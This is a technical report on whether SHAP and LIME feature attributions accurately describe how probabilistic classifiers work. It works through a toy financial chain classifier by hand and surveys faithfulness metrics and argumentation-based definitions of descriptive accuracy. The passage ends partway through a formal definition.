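# Descriptive accuracy: whether feature attributions reflect how a probabilistic classifier works

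## Probabilistic classifiers, SHAP and LIME

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is descriptively accurate when its content corresponds to how the model works. The people who receive explanations can rarely check this for themselves. A loan applicant who is told that a short credit history counted against her cannot see the formula behind the decision, and she may spend a year lengthening her credit history as a result. SHAP and LIME, two of the most popular tools for producing such explanations, give each input feature a signed number for its contribution to one output. A list of these numbers is called a feature attribution.

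Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, extended a 2022 conference paper that gave three formal definitions of descriptive accuracy and tested SHAP and LIME against them. They considered only probabilistic classifiers. Descriptive accuracy concerns the inside of a model as well as its inputs and outputs, so a definition that fits every conceivable model equally well would have little internal structure to refer to. Probabilistic classifiers are a broad family, and many of them explicitly represent which variables depend on which.

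### Discrete probabilistic classifiers

A classifier assigns a case to a class based on the case's features. The features are variables X₁, …, Xₘ, with m ≥ 2, and the class is given by one or more class variables C₁, …, Cₙ. In the discrete setting, each variable has its own set of possible values. An input x fixes one value for every feature.

What makes the classifier probabilistic is that it computes, for each class variable C and every value ω on the list of C, a probability P(C = ω | x). The most probable value is the resulting value:

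$$PC(C\mid x)=\arg\max_{\omega}\,P(C=\omega\mid x)$$

The resulting value is the output to be explained. If a medical classifier gives a patient probabilities of .5 for "low risk", .3 for "medium" and .2 for "high", the resulting value is the label "low risk", with a probability of .5. A different blood test result might have raised that probability to .9 without changing the label. SHAP and LIME, as used here, both explain the probability, so either method can give a feature a large attribution even when no change to that feature would alter the label.

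### Naive Bayes, Bayesian networks and chains

The simplest member of the family is the naive Bayes classifier. It has a class variable and a set of features, and it assumes that the features are independent of one another once the class is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(C=\omega\mid x)\;\propto\;P(C=\omega)\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(X_i=x_i\mid C=\omega)$$

where the sign ∝ means that the products for the different values of C still need scaling so that they add up to 1. With two classes the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Suppose the two classes are equally common, that the first feature's value is three times as frequent in class + as in class −, and that the second feature's value is half as frequent. The odds are 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5, and the probability of + is .60. Each feature multiplies the odds by its own factor, and that factor is the same whatever values the other features take. Few classifiers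 are so tidy.

Naive Bayes is a special case of the Bayesian network classifier. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles, with a node for each variable and arrows for probabilistic dependence. Each node has a table with the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it, and the product of the tables gives the joint probability of all the variables. In naive Bayes, the only arrows run from the class to the features. A tree-augmented naive Bayes classifier also allows each feature one arrow from another feature, so the factor that a feature contributes may vary with the other feature's value. An unrestricted Bayesian network classifier allows any arrows that don't create a cycle.

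A structural description of such a model lists the direct dependencies between its variables. Albini and colleagues write it as a set of pairs, where (V, W) means that V is a parent of W, and the values of W's parents completely determine the classifier's evaluation of W. In a Bayesian network classifier, they take the parents of a class variable to be its Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the class. For naive Bayes, that set is all the features. The pairs run from feature to class, opposite to the network's arrows, because they follow the direction in which the classifier computes its answer, while the arrows show how the probability tables are arranged.

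A chain classifier is a sequence of classifiers in which the class output by one is an input to the next. The builder chooses the order of the class variables. The first classifier computes its class from features alone, and each later one may use both features and the classes already computed. The links of a chain can be Bayesian network classifiers, decision trees (which run an input through a series of tests on single features) or any other models that output probabilities. The connections between the links provide a structural description even when the links' inner workings are hidden. Albini and colleagues tested naive Bayes, tree-augmented naive Bayes, chains of unrestricted Bayesian network classifiers and chains of tree-based classifiers.

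### The toy financial classifier

Both explanation methods can be worked through by hand on a small example from the same paper. It has four features and two classes, and each takes the value + or −. The features are the company's share price trend (s), devaluation of the currency (d), a healthy housing market (h) and a negative breaking news cycle (n). The classes are a drop in consumer confidence (c) and a problematic external event (e).

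Albini and colleagues present the classifier twice, first as a single table over all sixteen inputs and then as a chain of two smaller classifiers that gives the same answers. In the chain, the first classifier computes c from d, h and n. The second computes e from s and c:

| s | c | e | P(e = +) |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | .60 |
| + | − | − | 0 |
| − | + | + | 1 |
| − | − | − | .35 |

The paper gives the probability of whichever value results. The tables here always give the probability of +, to make averaging easier, so the paper's "c = − with .65" becomes .35. The next table combines both stages and covers all sixteen inputs in eight rows.

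| d | h | n | c | P(c = +) | P(e = +) if s = + | P(e = +) if s = − |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | .60 | .60 | 1 |
| + | + | − | − | .35 | 0 | .35 |
| + | − | + | + | 1 | .60 | 1 |
| + | − | − | + | .60 | .60 | 1 |
| − | + | + | + | .60 | .60 | 1 |
| − | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | .35 |
| − | − | + | + | 1 | .60 | 1 |
| − | − | − | − | .35 | 0 | .35 |

The column for c has + when n is +, or when h is − and d is +. In the story, confidence drops when the news is bad, or when the currency loses value while the housing market is unhealthy. Five of the eight rows have c = +.

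The first classifier passes only the resulting value of c to the second, without its probability. In the top row c is + with a probability of only .60, and in the third row it is + with certainty, but the second classifier receives the same + in both cases and returns the same probabilities for e. If the model instead averaged over the uncertainty about c, the all-plus input would have P(e = +) = .60 × .60 + .40 × 0 = .36, and the resulting value of e would be − rather than +.

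The structural description of the chain has five pairs: (d, c), (h, c), (n, c), (s, e) and (c, e). So d, h and n affect e only through c.

The input to explain has all four features (s, d, h and n) at +. For this input, the classifier assigns probability .60 to c = + and .60 to e = +. The task for SHAP and LIME is to determine how much each feature contributed to the .60 for e = +.

### The Shapley value

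SHAP is based on cooperative game theory, in which players who cooperate earn a joint gain and have to divide it. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed basing the division on what every possible coalition would gain with and without a given player. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, trace how the idea reached machine learning. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated a model's features as the players and defined a coalition's gain as the value of a model retrained on those features alone. Retraining for every subset takes a lot of computation, so in 2014 they proposed keeping one model and using its expected output with some of the features fixed. Lundberg and Lee built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this work in 2017. Other tools have since used Shapley values as input. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*,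 proposes a second classifier that tries to predict a person's protected attribute, such as gender, from the Shapley contributions behind the first classifier's decisions, and takes success as proof of unequal treatment.

Let N be the set of all m features, and let v(S) be the value of a coalition S of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

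The term in square brackets is the difference that feature i makes when it joins coalition S. The fraction is a weight that can be read as a probability. If the features arrive one at a time in a random order, with all m! orders equally likely, the fraction is the chance that the features in S are exactly the ones present when i arrives. The Shapley value is therefore the average difference that i makes on arrival. With four features there are 24 orders, and the weight is 1/4 if i arrives first, 1/4 if it arrives last, and 1/12 for each of the six possible coalitions of one or two features.

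In SHAP, v(S) is the classifier's expected output when only the features in S are known. So v(∅) is the average output over some reference population, and v(N) is the actual output for the input, here .60. The formula implies that the features' SHAP values add up to v(N) − v(∅), which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that SHAP is the only additive attribution that satisfies local accuracy, missingness (an absent feature receives zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's value does not fall). Albini and colleagues point out that none of these properties refers to the model's internal workings.

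### Two ways to fill in unknown features

A classifier needs a value for every feature, so to compute v(S), SHAP replaces the features outside S with values from a background distribution, usually a sample of the training data. There are two ways to make this replacement.

Interventional filling draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The features in S keep their values from the input, the others take values as they occur in the background, and v(S) is the average output over these mixtures:

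$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here f is the probability under explanation, x with the subscript S stands for the known values, and X with the barred subscript stands for the unknown features, drawn from their own distribution. Conditional filling draws the unknown features from those background cases that agree with the input on S:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

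Interventional and conditional filling agree when the features are independent in the background. When the features are correlated, the two can differ widely, as the first stage of the toy classifier shows. That stage computes c from d, h and n, and does not use s. Suppose that in the background s and n always have the same value, + in half of the cases and − in the other half, while d and h vary independently. Suppose also that only s = + is known. Under interventional filling, n still varies freely, and the expected P(c = +) is .5625, the same as with nothing known. Under conditional filling, n must also be +, and the expected P(c = +) rises to .80.

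For the all-plus input, the full Shapley formula with interventional filling gives s a value of 0 and n a value of +.18. With conditional filling, it gives them +.10 each, because in this background knowing one is as good as knowing the other.

Interventional filling runs the classifier on combinations that never occur in the background, such as s = + with n = −, where the classifier's behaviour may not matter to anyone. Conditional filling keeps to combinations that do occur, but it needs an estimate of how all the features vary together, and it mixes facts about the data into what is meant to be a description of the model. Lundberg and Lee defined the coalition value as a conditional expectation and then, to make it easier to compute, assumed that the features are independent, which in practice leads to interventional filling. A statement about "SHAP values" is therefore incomplete unless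 it specifies which filling produced them.

It is equally incomplete without the background. If the background for the toy classifier were the single input with all four features set to −, the Shapley value of d for e = + would be +.21. The calculation that follows uses a uniform background, in which all sixteen inputs are equally likely, and the value of d is about an eighth of that.

### SHAP for the toy input

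A uniform background makes the four features independent, so the choice between the two fillings does not arise. Each coalition value is then a plain average of entries in the last two columns of the table above. With nothing known it is the average of all sixteen entries, which comes to .566. With d = + known it is the average of the eight entries in the rows where d is +:

v({d}) = (.60 + 0 + .60 + .60 + 1 + .35 + 1 + 1) / 8 = .64375

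The Shapley value of d needs eight such comparisons, one for each coalition that d can join.

| Already known | Weight | v with d | v without d | Difference | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/4 | .64375 | .565625 | .078125 | .01953 |
| s | 1/12 | .45 | .375 | .075 | .00625 |
| h | 1/12 | .4875 | .4875 | 0 | 0 |
| n | 1/12 | .80 | .80 | 0 | 0 |
| s, h | 1/12 | .30 | .30 | 0 | 0 |
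| s, n | 1/12 | .60 | .60 | 0 | 0 |
| h, n | 1/12 | .80 | .80 | 0 | 0 |
| s, h, n | 1/4 | .60 | .60 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to .02578, which rounds to +.026, and only two rows contribute to it. Under the rule for c, the value of d matters only when h and n are both −, which cannot happen once SHAP has fixed either of them at its actual value of +. Of the 24 random orders, d contributes in the six where it comes first and the two where it comes second, after s, and contributes zero in the other sixteen.

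The remaining features go the same way:

- For h, the four coalitions without n contribute, all of them negatively, and the value is −.051.
- Learning that s is + lowers the expected output in every coalition, by between .1875 and .20, which gives s a value of −.195.
- All eight terms for n are positive. The largest comes from the coalition of s, d and h, where learning n = + lifts the expected output from .30 to .60. The total for n is +.255.

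The four values sum to .034, the gap between the actual output of .60 and the average output of .566. Rounded to two decimals, they are −.20 for s, .03 for d, −.05 for h and .25 for n, which match the figures Albini and colleagues report for this input.

Sixteen coalitions are few enough to evaluate in full. But the number doubles with each added feature, so for models with a realistic number of features the software estimates the values from a sample of coalitions, which introduces estimation error.

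### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. The method relies on the idea that a complicated function may be nearly linear close to a single point, and that the slopes of a linear approximation are easy to read. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the outputs, and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

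For tabular data, the documentation of the LIME software, *lime package*, describes the procedure's settings, and Garreau and von Luxburg give the mathematics.

1. LIME cuts each numerical feature into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data. A categorical feature, such as each of the four in the toy classifier, keeps its categories.
2. It generates altered inputs, 5,000 by default. For a categorical feature it draws a value according to how often each value occurs in the training data. It draws every feature separately, so correlations between features leave no trace in the altered inputs. In this respect LIME resembles SHAP with interventional filling.
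3. It recodes each altered input as a row of ones and zeros. A 1 means that the feature has the same value (or falls in the same bin) as in the original input, and a 0 means that it differs.
4. It runs the classifier on the altered inputs and records the probability of the class value under explanation.
5. It gives each altered input a weight that shrinks with the distance from the original.
6. It fits a linear model to the recorded probabilities by weighted least squares.

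The last step minimises

$$\sum_{t}\pi_t\Bigl(f(x_t)-\beta_0-\sum_{j}\beta_j z_{tj}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

where t runs over the altered inputs, π is the weight of an altered input, z holds its ones and zeros, and β₁, …, βₘ are the coefficients that the user sees. The second term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero. By default λ is 1, and Garreau and von Luxburg found that against thousands of samples the penalty makes virtually no difference. They also proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, and gave a formula for these values. That makes it possible to say what LIME outputs for a small classifier without running it.

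The weight is where the word "local" in LIME's name comes in. For an altered input that differs from the original in k features it is

$$\pi=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{k}{2\nu^2}\Bigr)$$

with a width ν that the user may set. The documentation gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Four features make that 1.5, so 2ν² is 4.5 and the weight is exp(−k/4.5). Garreau and von Luxburg state the default differently, as the square root of 0.75 times the number of features, which for four features would mean exp(−k/6). The documentation describes the software as people install it, and the main calculation below follows it. The gap between the two turns out to be small.

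With exp(−k/4.5), an altered input that differs from the original in one feature has a weight of .80. The weights for two, three and four features are .64, .51 and .41. Even the input with all four features reversed therefore has about two fifths of the original's weight, which is rather high for a classifier this small.

### LIME for the toy input

The figures in this part were calculated from the toy table for this report, not taken from a publication. They assume a training set in which + and − are equally frequent for every feature, enough samples for random variation to average out, and no ridge penalty. All four features stay in the linear model because the default limit is ten.

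We begin without weights, so all sixteen inputs count equally. Since the features are uncorrelated, the least-squares coefficient of a feature is the average output where the feature is + minus the average output where it is −. For d, these averages are .64375 and .4875, so the coefficient is +.156. For h, the averages are swapped, so the coefficient is −.156. The coefficient of s is −.381 and that of n is +.469. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for very large widths gives the same numbers when the number of bins is two.

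The default weights change the coefficients of three of the features only slightly. They have the same effect as giving each feature a .555 probability of keeping its value of + and a .445 probability of switching to −. The features remain uncorrelated, and each coefficient is still the difference between two averages, which are now weighted. For d, the averages are .624 and .501, so its coefficient falls to +.123. The coefficient for h is −.154, close to its previous value.

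The rule for c explains the asymmetry. Switching d changes c only if h and n are both −, which requires two departures from the original input, and such inputs get less weight. Switching h changes c if n is − and d is +, which requires only one departure. The width that Garreau and von Luxburg state would give +.131 for d and −.155 for h, and would leave all signs unchanged.

| Feature | SHAP, uniform background | LIME, no weights | LIME, default weights |
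|---|---|---|---|
| s | −.195 | −.381 | −.383 |
| d | +.026 | +.156 | +.123 |
| h | −.051 | −.156 | −.154 |
| n | +.255 | +.469 | +.469 |

Both methods give s and h a minus sign and d and n a plus sign, though some of the signs and sizes do not describe the classifier accurately. The sizes differ considerably between the methods, and much of the difference comes from units. A SHAP value compares a feature at + with the same feature unknown, which under a uniform background means + half of the time. A LIME coefficient compares + with −, which is twice the step. The unweighted LIME coefficient of d, .156, is exactly double the .078 in the first row of the Shapley table, which is the difference that d makes when nothing else is known. LIME in effect uses only that difference, while SHAP averages it with what d adds to the other coalitions, which is zero for six of them, and so gives a much smaller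 number.

LIME's coefficients also need not add up to any particular value. Its fitted line gives the all-plus input a probability of .594 with the default weights and .609 without them, while the classifier gives .60. SHAP recovers the .60 exactly, by construction.

Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that Lundberg and Lee designed for arbitrary models, resembles LIME in that it also gets its attributions from a weighted least-squares fit on rows of ones and zeros. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, it differs from LIME in that it does no binning and its weights are chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. With four features, those weights are 1/4 for coalitions of one or three features and 1/8 for coalitions of two, and the fit must match the empty and full coalitions exactly. An input with one feature left in place therefore counts as much as an input with three, whereas in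 LIME the weight falls steadily with every feature that changes. A zero in LIME marks a feature that has taken another value, while a zero in Kernel SHAP marks a feature whose value comes from the background, where it may well be + again.

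## What descriptive accuracy means and what it is confused with

### Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy

Albini and colleagues took the term "descriptive accuracy" from *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which identifies two places where an interpretation can go wrong. The model may approximate the relationships in the data badly, and the interpretation method may approximate the model badly. Predictive accuracy is success at the first step, and researchers measure it on test data. Descriptive accuracy is success at the second, the degree to which a method "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine learning models". Murdoch and colleagues added a third standard, relevancy, which an interpretation meets if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they care about. A patient and a statistician may want different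 explanations of the same genetic model, and both explanations can be accurate.

One of their examples shows how much the two accuracies can differ. A model trained on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The hospitals that supplied the data had treated asthmatic patients aggressively, which lowered their death rate. "Asthma lowers the risk" is therefore a true description of the model but a false medical claim, and a hospital that acted on it would have given asthmatic patients lower priority. The model was in a form that people could read, so the researchers found the error and corrected it.

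Murdoch and colleagues describe a common conflict between predictive and descriptive accuracy. A simple model is easy to describe correctly, but predicting well from complicated data may require a complicated model that is hard to describe. Their example of a simple model is a list of seven if-then rules for stroke risk, learned from 12,586 patients. A doctor can work through the whole list in her head, so the model serves as its own explanation. The opposite strategy is to train whatever model predicts best and explain it afterwards with a method such as SHAP or LIME. Adding the explanation doesn't change predictive accuracy, so any new error is in the description of the model. The conflict does not always arise, since the stroke rules also predicted about as well as competing models.

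*Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (Liu and Udell, 2020) examines how feature rankings change as a model's predictive accuracy falls. On 25 datasets, Liu and Udell trained classifiers on decreasing shares of the training data, drew 200 random resamples at each size, and compared the resulting rankings. The rankings became more consistent as predictive accuracy rose. The coefficients of a plain logistic regression gave the best overall rankings where every type of model predicted well, and SHAP applied to boosted trees did best where all of them predicted poorly. But consistency is a weak measure of descriptive accuracy, because a method that returned the same wrong ranking 200 times would be perfectly consistent. Liu and Udell treat one of their two measures only as an upper limit on the chance of finding the true ranking.

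Descriptive accuracy is hard to measure directly because nobody has a list of the true relationships inside a large model. Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers often rely instead on a few hand-picked explanations that look reasonable. As a partial remedy, they suggest simulations in which researchers generate data from a known rule, train a model on it until it is nearly perfect, and check whether the explanations recover the rule. Even then, the model may have reached the right outputs in a different way.

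### The patient and the blood value

Albini and colleagues use an imagined patient to show why descriptive accuracy matters. A medical system predicts that she has a high risk of a disease, and its explanation mentions a high value in her blood test. She trusts the system, so she changes her habits to bring the value down. In fact, the value did not affect the prediction, which would have been the same if the value had been low.

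A user who finds out that a diagnostic system's explanation was inaccurate will trust the system less, even if the diagnosis was correct. If she never finds out, she will keep trusting the system that misled her, and it will stay in use. Albini and colleagues draw here on a distinction by Jacovi and co-authors between trust, which is an attitude that users have, and trustworthiness, which is a system's ability to keep some contract with them. Either can exist without the other, so surveys of user trust cannot show that explanations are accurate.

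Albini and colleagues class an unnoticed error in an explanation as a form of unfairness. They cite the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose principle of fairness includes that AI should never lead to people "being deceived or unjustifiably impaired in their freedom of choice". The patient used false information to choose what to work on. (Lowering the value may still be good for her health, because the explanation was about the prediction and not about what causes the disease. The asthma case shows that the two can differ.) Most fairness research is about systems that treat some groups worse than others, but a system with false explanations can wrong everyone who relies on them even if it treats all groups alike.

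### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the model, reproduces the model's outputs. LIME, for example, fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs around one input. Albini and colleagues consider fidelity close to predictive accuracy because both concern only inputs and outputs.

The toy classifier shows how a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still misdescribe the model. Its first stage computes the drop in consumer confidence, c, from the currency, the housing market and the news (d, h and n). Suppose again that the share price trend, s, always equals n in the data. A copy of the first stage's table with s in place of n then gives the same probabilities as the original for every case in the data. Someone who reads the copy as an explanation will conclude that the share price affects consumer confidence, although the classifier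 does not use the share price at that stage. Inputs in which s and n differ would expose the mistake, but the data contain none.

An explanation can also be accurate but reproduce very little. "The bad news cycle speaks for a drop in confidence" is true of this classifier for the all-plus input, but no one could fill in the table from it. In *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that an explanation can be correct but too coarse to be useful.

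Plausibility is the degree to which people find an explanation convincing. Murdoch and colleagues mention a classifier that separated pictures of huskies from pictures of wolves by checking for snow. Most viewers would accept a false explanation that highlighted the animal's face, and a true one that highlighted the snow would look to them like a malfunction. They can't tell which is true by looking at the picture, because they judge by how they would have recognised the animal themselves. Albini and colleagues cite tests by Adebayo and co-authors in which some methods for highlighting image regions did not depend on the model's parameters. Looking at the highlighted images could mislead a viewer about this.

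Bin Yu, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, returned to the problem in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026). The paper keeps the three standards as the first of five tiers of evaluation and warns that interpretation methods can persuade experts with plausible-seeming rationalizations. It recommends blind review with controls. In a study of an inherited heart disease, biologists judged interactions between genes without knowing which ones the method had ranked highly, and the researchers mixed in middling and random ones. This guards against persuasion but does not quite test descriptive accuracy, because the biologists judged whether an interaction made sense in the heart, and a model may have learned something else.

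In practice many people use plausibility as the test. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Published research looks more careful at first sight. The same paper had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 56% of them claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Only 11% contained a formal definition of what their explanations were meant to achieve. (These percentages are approximate, as the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers.)

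### Scores that delete features

Most scores for faithfulness work by removal. If an explanation has picked out the features that matter, removing them should change the output. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared six such scores for models that classify text. One of the best known is comprehensiveness:

$$\text{COMP}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\bigl(p(x)-p(x\setminus x_{:q\%})\bigr)$$

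Here p is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, and the second term is that probability after deleting the q percent of words that the explanation ranks highest. B contains the percentages 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. A larger average drop is better. Sufficiency instead keeps only the top words, and a smaller drop is better. A third score measures what fraction of the words must be deleted before the predicted label changes.

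Albini and colleagues object that such scores treat the classifier as a black box and reveal little about how it works. For example, in the first stage of the toy classifier, P(c = +) is .60 for the all-plus input. Here, "deleting" a feature means switching it to −. One explanation ranks n first and h second, both of which the classifier uses for c. Another ranks n first and s second, although the classifier never uses s for c. Deleting n lowers the probability to .35 in both cases. Deleting h as well raises it back to .60, because h = + was lowering the probability of c, while deleting s as well leaves it at .35. The average drop over the two steps is .125 for the first explanation and .25 for the second, so the explanation that includes an unused feature gets the better score. Deleting only features with a positive sign would avoid this result but leave h untested.

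The scores also contradict one another. Chan and colleagues compare four explanations of one model's prediction for a short film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked first on the score based on label changes and last on sufficiency. An explanation that measured each word's importance by leaving it out also received opposite ranks on the two scores.

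To find out which score to trust, Chan and colleagues paired explanations from real methods with random numbers and counted how often each score rated the real explanation higher. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. Comprehensiveness did best, at about 76%. A score based only on whether deleting the top word changes the label managed about 9%, mainly because the label seldom changes, so most pairs end in a tie. The test can't show whether a score would detect one false entry in an otherwise sound explanation, which is the more common worry with SHAP and LIME. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) extended the test to explanations in ordinary language by editing the models themselves, which gives researchers better grounds for calling one explanation more faithful than another.

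One problem is that a text with words removed is unlike anything the model saw in training. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out that the model is unlikely to process such a fragment by the same reasoning as the full sentence. The output may therefore change because the text is damaged, regardless of which words were removed.

### The same explanation under two kinds of removal

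Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the manner of removal matters. They tested seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, with 500 examples per dataset. The tasks were judging the sentiment of short reviews, judging long reviews, sorting news by topic, and deciding how one sentence relates logically to another. One explanation method used the models' attention weights, and the other used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word.

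For each text they kept the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) that the explanation ranked highest and removed the rest in one of two ways. Deletion simply cut them out. Retrieval infill replaced them with stretches of other texts from the same dataset, after filtering out words that would give away the label. Then they computed how much of the prediction had survived:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input})-s(\text{empty input})}$$

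where s is the model's score for its prediction. If the full review scores .78, an empty input .50 and the kept words .72, the retention is .22/.28, or 79%. They repeated this with 50 random sets of equally many tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance should come out near 50%.

The attention explanations for Llama 3.2 on the sentence-relation task had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, although the model and the highlighted tokens were the same in both tests. The gradient explanations for that model stayed between 83% and 84%. Attention therefore looks slightly better than gradients when tested with deletion and much worse when tested with infill.

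This was the most extreme case. Across the 21 comparisons of attention explanations on short texts, deletion gave a higher win rate than infill in two thirds, and the median gap was 1.7 percentage points. On long reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for most models. Llama 3.2, for example, scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill. So no fixed correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

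Some explanations did no better than the random sets. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%. Half of these were within five points of 50%, so "no better than chance" is a fairer description than "worse than chance". In one clear failure, the gradient method highlighted "a" and "movie" in a review that called a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", and every random set did better. In a separate test on the older language model BERT, LIME's words beat random ones by a statistically significant margin in 11.4% of the short reviews and in none of the long ones.

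Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with the words that human annotators marked as reasons. The absolute correlation was below .04 in each of three models, which supports treating plausibility and faithfulness as separate properties.

Infill can make a good explanation fail because the borrowed text has its own meaning, which can change the prediction. In the sentence-relation task, it may also change the correct answer. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. Tabular data raises the same difficulty, since "removing" a feature means choosing a replacement, as SHAP does with interventional or conditional filling.

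### "Descriptive accuracy" in computer security

In computer security research, "descriptive accuracy" refers to a deletion score. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) remove the k features that an explanation ranks highest and record the model's new score for the class it originally predicted. The lower this score, the more accurate they consider the explanation. They applied this and other criteria to six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four systems that detect malware or vulnerable code. In one code snippet, LIME gave negative relevance to two variables that received positive relevance from a method that traces relevance back through the network's layers. The explanations differ on whether these variables count for or against the prediction, and a score for the top features as a group does not show which is right.

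*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) still uses "descriptive accuracy" in this sense. It reports a curve of detection accuracy falling as the top features are removed, from about 0.7 to 0.3 on one dataset. The features were missing in training as well as in testing, so the curve shows how useful they are to newly trained models, which is different from how the original model works.

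### Explanations as arguments

Murdoch and colleagues defined descriptive accuracy as a matter of degree and did not specify how to measure it. Albini and colleagues instead stated conditions that an explanation either meets or fails, and a single false entry makes it fail.

Descriptive accuracy can be explained using Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments. In its simplest form, an argument has a claim, data that support it, and a warrant, the often unstated link from the data to the claim. In an explanation of a classifier, the claim is the classifier's resulting value and the data are the features or relations that the explanation lists. In "The application fails because the credit history is short", the claim is that the application fails and the data are the short credit history. The warrant would be something like "this classifier gives applicants with short histories a lower probability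 of approval".

In everyday argument, the warrant can be any belief about the world that the listener shares, but Albini and colleagues require it to be a fact about the classifier. A listener who thinks that short credit histories are risky will supply her own warrant and find an explanation that cites one convincing, whether or not the classifier has that link. The three notions of descriptive accuracy that Albini and colleagues define differ in the link they require. Naive accuracy requires that changing a feature makes some difference, dialectical accuracy requires that it makes a difference in the stated direction, and structural accuracy requires that a stated relation is present in the structural description.

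A claim, data and a warrant alone cannot represent reasons against the claim. Albini and colleagues represent such reasons with bipolar argumentation frameworks, which consist of a set of arguments and two relations among them, attack and support. Explanations can then differ in whether they list features or relations between variables, and in whether they attach signs. The table gives an example of each combination for e = + and the all-plus input. The examples only illustrate the forms, and not all of them are accurate.

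| | Without signs | With signs |
|---|---|---|
| Features | *Unipolar:* s, d, h, n | *Bipolar:* d and n for, s and h against |
| Relations | *Relational unipolar:* (s, e), (c, e) | *Relational bipolar:* (n, c) and (c, e) for, (h, c) and (s, e) against |

A unipolar explanation is a triple ⟨F, C, x⟩ of a set of features F, the class variable C and the input x. A bipolar explanation replaces F with two sets, F₊ and F₋, which must not overlap, because a feature in both could confuse the user. The relational forms replace the features in these sets with pairs (V, W), where V has a role in determining W. Any list of features can be rewritten as relations by pairing each feature with the class, but the relational forms can also include the intermediate class c, through which the news affects e. Naive descriptive accuracy applies to all four forms, dialectical to the two bipolar forms, and structural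 to the two relational forms.

### From attributions to signed sets

SHAP and LIME produce numbers, so Albini and colleagues need a conversion before they can apply the definitions. Let w(x, Xᵢ, C) be the number that a method gives to feature Xᵢ. Then

$$F_+=\{X_i : w(x,X_i,C)>0\},\qquad F_-=\{X_i : w(x,X_i,C)<0\}$$

and features with exactly zero drop out. For the toy input, SHAP's values become a bipolar explanation with d and n in F₊ and s and h in F₋. LIME's coefficients were different numbers with the same signs, so they produce exactly the same explanation.

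The conversion discards the sizes of the attributions. SHAP gave n about ten times as much as d, but both are now just members of F₊. The conversion also discards the sum of the attributions, so SHAP's local accuracy has no counterpart in a pair of sets. It discards the point of comparison too, since "d is a reason for e" leaves open whether the alternative is d unknown, as in SHAP, or d = −, as in LIME.

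A value close to zero therefore counts as much as a large one. This matters especially for LIME, which works from random samples and will almost never give an irrelevant feature a coefficient of exactly zero, so chance may decide which set the feature joins. Albini and colleagues also allow a shorter version that keeps only the k strongest features on each side. With k = 1, the toy explanation contains only n for and s against. The shorter version omits features with small attributions, along with any false claims about them.

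Someone who sees SHAP's output as a bar chart can see the size of each attribution, and may ignore a bar as short as d's. The signed sets are closer to the explanations that patients and loan applicants get, which are often a few reasons in words, without numbers.

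## Naive descriptive accuracy: does each named feature make a difference?

Naive descriptive accuracy is the weakest of the three notions. It disregards signs and sizes, and requires only that every feature in an explanation makes some difference to the output when it changes on its own. Let ω be the resulting value of class C for the input x. Albini and colleagues count a unipolar explanation ⟨F, C, x⟩ as naively accurate if, for every feature Xᵢ in F, there is an input x′ such that

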